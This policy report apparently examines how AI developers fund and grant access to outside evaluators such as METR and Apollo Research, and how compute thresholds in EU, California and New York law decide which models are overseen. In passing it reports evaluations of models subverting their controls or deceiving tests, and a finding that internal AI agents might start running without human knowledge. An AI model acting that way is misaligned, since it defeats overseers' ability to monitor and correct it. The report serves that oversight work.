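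Anthropic's first choice was the consulting company Accenture. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Spread evenly, Anthropic's share would be at least $200 million a year, nearly three times METR's $71 million in commitments. Accenture also has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

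Anthropic said that the money should come from a shared fund or from governments, but that neither option existed yet. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Direct payment is hard to reconcile with that rule. If several developers paid into a common fund and someone else chose the evaluators, no single company could punish a critical report by ending a contract.

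METR has a different arrangement. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report from October 2026, describes three tiers of access for evaluators at Anthropic. In the first, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. In the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions, which they may challenge in public. Six METR staff have the third, which adds access similar to an employee's.

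In November, OpenAI announced its own programme with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) set out some of the terms. The table compares these with the terms of two of Anthropic's arrangements.

| Evaluator and developer | What it examines | Access | Control over publication |
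|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people with office space and internal systems, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological part of a risk report | First tier | Anthropic must approve |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their alignment or the controls on them | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
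| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December 2026; a handful of models | OpenAI can request redactions; no published results on models that are only in internal use |

METR also has an agreement with OpenAI to look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training, a role closer to a contractor's than an auditor's. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's findings are primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, though the company will also publish what it learns.

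Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, and OpenAI provides the compute, devices and workspace. This removes most of the cost problem for the evaluator but leaves OpenAI in control of the conditions. OpenAI approves the staff who take part, checking for issues such as security risks and conflicts of interest, and decides on requests for more access. Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI declined and how those refusals affected its conclusions. It can also appeal to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted report.

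The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious restriction, because Hobbhahn is most concerned about those models. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests missed deception in an unreleased model, the committee would learn of it but the public might not.

Several researchers consider OpenAI's terms too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research's team, it has to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this kind of work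 exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of Altman's promise. Transluce itself describes its access as not comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

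METR's independence is also disputed. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to be one. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that if METR were held to the rules for financial auditors, it would probably have to withdraw.

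METR has nevertheless published findings that the companies probably did not welcome. Its *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that AI agents inside such companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running on a small scale without human knowledge. Anthropic also gave up any veto over METR's conclusions a month after Gyges wrote. But the right to publish a warning does not give METR the power to stop a release, and Anthropic could presumably end the arrangement, since it entered voluntarily.

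Finding enough staff is the harder problem. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory, and notes that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. If METR placed six people at each of the four companies in its study, it would need 24, almost all of its current technical staff. Accenture could probably provide more people, but they would come from a company that Anthropic pays.

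Small evaluators also have to protect the secrets they see. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole an access key for public models, though METR believes they obtained no sensitive information. Such incidents give developers a legitimate reason to keep evaluators on company hardware and premises, which also makes it easier for developers to control what evaluators can do.

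### Audits that developers cannot refuse

OpenAI says its programme supports its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September 2026. Companies that signed it pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. So far, Anthropic and OpenAI have chosen the outside testers themselves, and OpenAI counts pilots of six weeks or four months towards its pledge. Outside testers can cite this pledge when they ask for access, but the developers still decide whom to admit and on what terms.

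Governments can apply more pressure. In June 2026, as Hashim describes, the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet because of concerns about its cyber capabilities. Officials approved access customer by customer during a preview period, and the delay was reportedly meant in part to let the government finish its own testing framework. An evaluator with government backing would not have to stay on good terms with the developer to get enough time. In this case, though, there was no agreed standard for deciding when the model was safe to release.

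Google has called for audits of frontier models under government supervision, and Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028. Compulsory audits would solve the problem Chan describes, because a developer could no longer refuse. But compulsion alone would not make auditors independent, because an auditor chosen and paid by the developer would have a reason to keep its client satisfied, as Accenture has now. If a public body collected a levy from developers and distributed it, the companies would pay for audits without choosing their auditors. Even then, an annual audit could miss a model trained and released between audits, so testers would still need access during the year.

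## Deciding which models to oversee as training gets cheaper

Before a government can require audits or safety reports, it has to define which models need them. Laws in the EU, California and New York use training compute, applying extra duties to models trained with more than a stated number of operations. As training methods improve, developers can build equally capable models below such a threshold. Rising budgets also push many more models above it.

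### Why laws count operations

A regulator would ideally choose which models to oversee by how dangerous they are, but nobody can test a model before it exists. Training compute is easier to predict because developers plan large runs in advance. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that, according to the recitals of the EU's AI Act, a developer should know before finishing a model whether it will cross the Act's compute threshold.

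Compute is also a rough guide to capability. Ord (2025) explains in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a report for the research centre GovAI, that larger training runs have fairly predictably produced more capable models, and that worrying abilities are likely to appear in the most capable ones. A compute threshold therefore lets regulators supervise a handful of models and leave the rest alone.

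Finally, a compute threshold exempts small developers because large runs are expensive. At the H100 prices and 40% utilisation used earlier, a run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $18 million and one of 10²⁶ about $176 million. A university group stays below either threshold, so it doesn't have to prove anything to be exempt.

Training compute is much harder for outsiders to measure than for developers. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* lists 33 models, none newer than mid-2025, that probably took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, and another 22 that might have. When developers publish too little, Epoch AI estimates compute from test scores. For models whose compute was known, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for Qwen-2.5 72B was 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, above the EU's threshold, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴.

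Even experts disagree about which models have crossed a threshold. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* claims that no current model exceeds 10²⁶ operations, but Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, used 4.6 × 10²⁶. Epoch AI's figure is more credible because it is based on the model's training time and hardware.

### The thresholds in three laws

| Law | Training compute | Who has the full duties | Cost of a run at the threshold |
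|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations | Any provider of such a model | About $18 million |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million | About $176 million |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million | About $176 million |

Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, part of the AI Act, a model above the EU's threshold is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and therefore to pose a systemic risk. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a provider can contest this with evidence about what the model can do. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk. The criteria in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria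 for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* include the number of parameters and the size or quality of the training data.

Whether DeepSeek-V4-Pro exceeds the EU's compute threshold depends on which training compute is counted. Its pretraining took an estimated 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, 3% below the threshold. But the law counts cumulative compute, and the estimate leaves out attention, the specialist models and reinforcement learning, so the true total is probably above the threshold.

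California's law, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, explicitly counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward its threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Every developer above that threshold must publish basic information about a new model and report serious safety incidents. Only those with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments. Brookings estimates that five to eight companies fall under the law.

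New York's legislature adopted the same definitions in Senate bill *S. 8828* but exempted academic research at the state's universities. Neither state requires an independent audit. New York's original law did, but lawmakers removed the requirement in March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

### Capable models below the threshold

If better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of f each year, a capability that first took C₀ operations takes

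C = C₀ / fᵗ

after t years. At a factor of 3 a year, the amount falls from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ in

ln(10) / ln(3) ≈ 2.1 years

By then, a model just below the EU's threshold would be as capable as one trained with 10²⁶ operations today. It would also be much cheaper to train, because it would need fewer operations and chips would have improved. If chip performance per dollar rises by a factor of 1.49 a year, the $176 million run would cost about $8 million.

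The time depends heavily on how fast algorithmic efficiency improves, and published estimates range widely. At 1.57 times a year, the lowest estimate described earlier, the same fall takes about five years, and at 16 times a year it takes ten months. The higher estimates, which include gains from training on a stronger model's output, are probably the better guide here.

New York's original law also covered models that developers made by distilling a frontier model, even with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, if the compute cost more than $5 million. Lawmakers removed that clause too. California's legislature acknowledges in its findings that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

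### Too many models above the threshold

A fixed compute threshold also covers more models every year. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the number by first estimating the size of the largest future training run from investment, chip prices and run length. It then assumes other models will be spread out below the largest roughly as they have been since 2010, and counts those above each threshold.

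| By the start of | Models above 10²⁶ operations, central projection | Range across scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10 | – |
| 2027 | About 30 | About 10 to 80 |
| 2028 | 80 | – |
| 2030 | 235 | 61 to 528 |

In the low scenario, investment in the largest computing cluster levels off at $30 billion, and in the high one it reaches $1 trillion by 2030. Epoch AI counts only notable models, such as those that set records or attract many users, and treats all versions built on one training run as a single model. A regulator that counted every released version separately would have more models to supervise.

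The EU will have many models to oversee sooner. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a GovAI forecast, projects that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations by the end of 2028. The forecast also uses Epoch AI's data, so the two projections are not independent.

Evaluating all 235 models would cost about $24 million at $100,000 each, or $235 million at $1 million each. Finding enough staff would be harder than finding the money. Epoch AI's central projection implies almost 80 new models a year between 2028 and 2030. If each evaluation took one or two weeks, as METR's do, testers would have to run two or three at a time all year.

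Many of these models would no longer be the most capable available. Epoch AI expects 10²⁶ operations to be average for a notable model by 2030. But an average model in 2030 may be more dangerous than the best model of 2026, so a regulator can't safely ignore it just because others are more capable.

### Buying capability with inference

A model trained below a threshold can become more capable if its users let it reason for longer. Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ operations that uses 10,000 times as much inference to perform like one trained with 10²⁷. This would be far too expensive for a service with millions of users, but it might not be for someone planning a single attack. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, an answer with that much inference would cost $100.

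Ruiloba Portilla looked for this effect in public test results. He grouped models by training compute and by the number of tokens they used, then averaged the ten best scores in each group. On four tests, mostly of science, maths and reasoning, extra tokens brought diminishing gains, and eventually scores stopped improving. This held in every half-year period he examined. At any given number of tokens, models with more training compute scored higher.

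He then estimated an exchange rate between training and inference. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁵ operations needed 111,300 tokens, while models trained with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million. He concludes that saving one order of magnitude (a factor of 10) in training costs about 1.4 orders of magnitude in inference, or a factor of 25. However, his own token counts give

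log₁₀(1,600,000 / 111,300) ≈ 1.2

or a factor of about 14. The post does not explain the difference. Both values are within the range of 1 to 2 that Villalobos and Atkinson of Epoch AI estimated in 2023.

The choice of rate makes a large difference over several orders of magnitude. In Ord's example, replacing a factor of 1,000 in training compute takes 10,000 times as much inference. It would take about 16,000 times as much at the post's rate and 3,000 times as much at the rate implied by the post's token counts.

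Counting tokens also overstates how much compute the substitution takes. A model trained with less compute is usually smaller, so it uses fewer operations per token. Under Chinchilla's rule, a model with a tenth of the training compute has about a third of the parameters, so generating 14 times as many tokens would take only about 4.5 times as many operations. Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges that tokens are an imprecise measure for this reason.

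Substituting inference for training also works better for some tasks than for others. He compared two open-weight models that OpenAI released on the same day, the larger of which took nine times as much training compute. The larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller one gained more on a customer-service test. The larger model tended to gain more on harder tests, which suggests that inference is a poor replacement for training on the most difficult work. But the comparison rests on one pair of models, each tested at only two levels of reasoning effort.

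These results weaken the case that inference will make thresholds useless, and Ord does not argue for abandoning them. He expects the models with the most training compute to remain the most capable, since they benefit from inference too. But the tests provide little evidence about hacking, where AISI found that success was still rising at 50 million tokens. Ruiloba Portilla also did not study repeated attempts, which are an obvious strategy for an attacker.

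### Using inference to train the next model

Developers can also use inference to produce training data. Ord describes a cycle in which a developer lets a model reason at length, trains a new model to give equally good answers without the long reasoning, and repeats the process with the new model.

Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, a model that plays the board game Go, guided a search through possible moves, which made it play much better than it could alone. The developers then trained it to choose the moves the search had found. After 40 days and 29 million games, the model reached a rating of 5,185 with search, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without search, it still reached 3,055, a professional level.

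Nobody has shown publicly that a similar cycle works for language models, and it may stall quickly. Good answers to many real questions are hard to recognise, unlike a win in Go. Ruiloba Portilla considers such a cycle a more serious challenge to thresholds than longer reasoning by finished models, because inference is becoming cheaper.

Whether such a model crosses a threshold depends on how the law counts. Ord says that inference used during training counts towards the EU's total. The two state laws add up the original run and any later changes to the same model, but they don't mention data generated by an earlier model. A developer that trained a new model on an old model's output might therefore start counting from zero.

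A company could also keep such a model for internal use. The EU's duties apply only once a provider places a model on the EU market, so Ord warns that a developer could make large advances without outsiders knowing. California and New York partly close this gap by requiring large developers to send regulators summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

### Raising or lowering the threshold

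All three laws provide for revision. Article 51 requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when necessary, and lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend changes every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can make them. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Changes will therefore probably take longer than they would have under that version.

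It is less clear which way the threshold should move. It would have to rise about fivefold a year to keep up with the training compute of the largest models, but fall by a factor of three a year to keep covering the same capability. Starting from 10²⁶ operations, the threshold after two years would be 2.5 × 10²⁷ under the first approach and 1.1 × 10²⁵ under the second, a difference of more than 200 times. California asks for definitions that apply to models "at the frontier", which suggests raising the threshold. That would limit the regulator's workload, but it would drop models that are no less dangerous than when the law first covered them.

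MIRI has proposed much lower thresholds as part of an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. Developers would have to declare training runs above 10²² operations and get them approved, and runs above 10²⁴ would be illegal. At the prices used here, a run at the lower threshold costs about $18,000. The Agora run on volunteers' graphics cards would have needed approval, and both DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Marin's donated run would have broken the ban. Thresholds this low would keep covering powerful models for longer as training becomes more efficient, but small developers would no longer be exempt.

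Ord suggests a compromise with two thresholds. A law could cover all models pretrained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as well as those above 10²⁴ that developers have trained to reason at length. He accepts that this would lose some of the clarity that is the main advantage of a threshold.

### Looking at the company instead

New York's original law included thresholds in dollars. It covered a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations only if the compute also cost more than $100 million. A fixed dollar threshold goes out of date as chips improve. If the cost of compute fell by a factor of 1.49 a year, repeating the $176 million run would cost less than $100 million after about 17 months, and the law would not have covered the resulting model.

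Revenue does not have this problem, and outsiders can check it more easily than training compute. A revenue threshold also puts the heaviest duties on companies that can afford them. New York uses the same test to fund oversight, requiring developers with more than $500 million in revenue to cover the regulator's costs.

But a developer's revenue is a weak indicator of how dangerous its models are. A start-up with billions from investors and few customers could train a model above 10²⁶ operations and still avoid the full duties. In both states, the revenue test applies only to developers that have passed the compute threshold, so a rich company whose models all stay below 10²⁶ isn't covered. A law that regulated the largest developers as companies, with no compute condition, would close that gap. It would also cover their unreleased models, which is why Ord sees some merit in the idea. But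 it still wouldn't cover a small company that cheaply matched last year's best model.

### Testing what models can do

Regulators could instead choose models by testing them for dangerous capabilities, with plenty of compute for inference. This would include an efficient small model that is dangerous and leave out a large harmless one. The EU's law already allows this approach, because the Commission can classify a model by its capabilities. Ord notes that California's law does not.

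Someone has to pay for tests just to find out which models need oversight. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10²³ operations. Testing them all would cost about $3.2 million at $10,000 each, or $32 million at $100,000 each, which is more than twice what METR sought for all its work in 2026. Developers would also learn whether the law applied to them only after they had paid for training.

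A regulator could save money by using compute as a first filter and tests as a second. Running the $10,000 test on all 324 models and the $100,000 test on the most capable tenth would cost about $6.4 million. The saving depends on the cheap test ranking the models correctly, which a small token budget may prevent. The regulator would also have to repeat the cheap test from time to time, because better scaffolds and cheaper inference can make a model more dangerous after it has passed.
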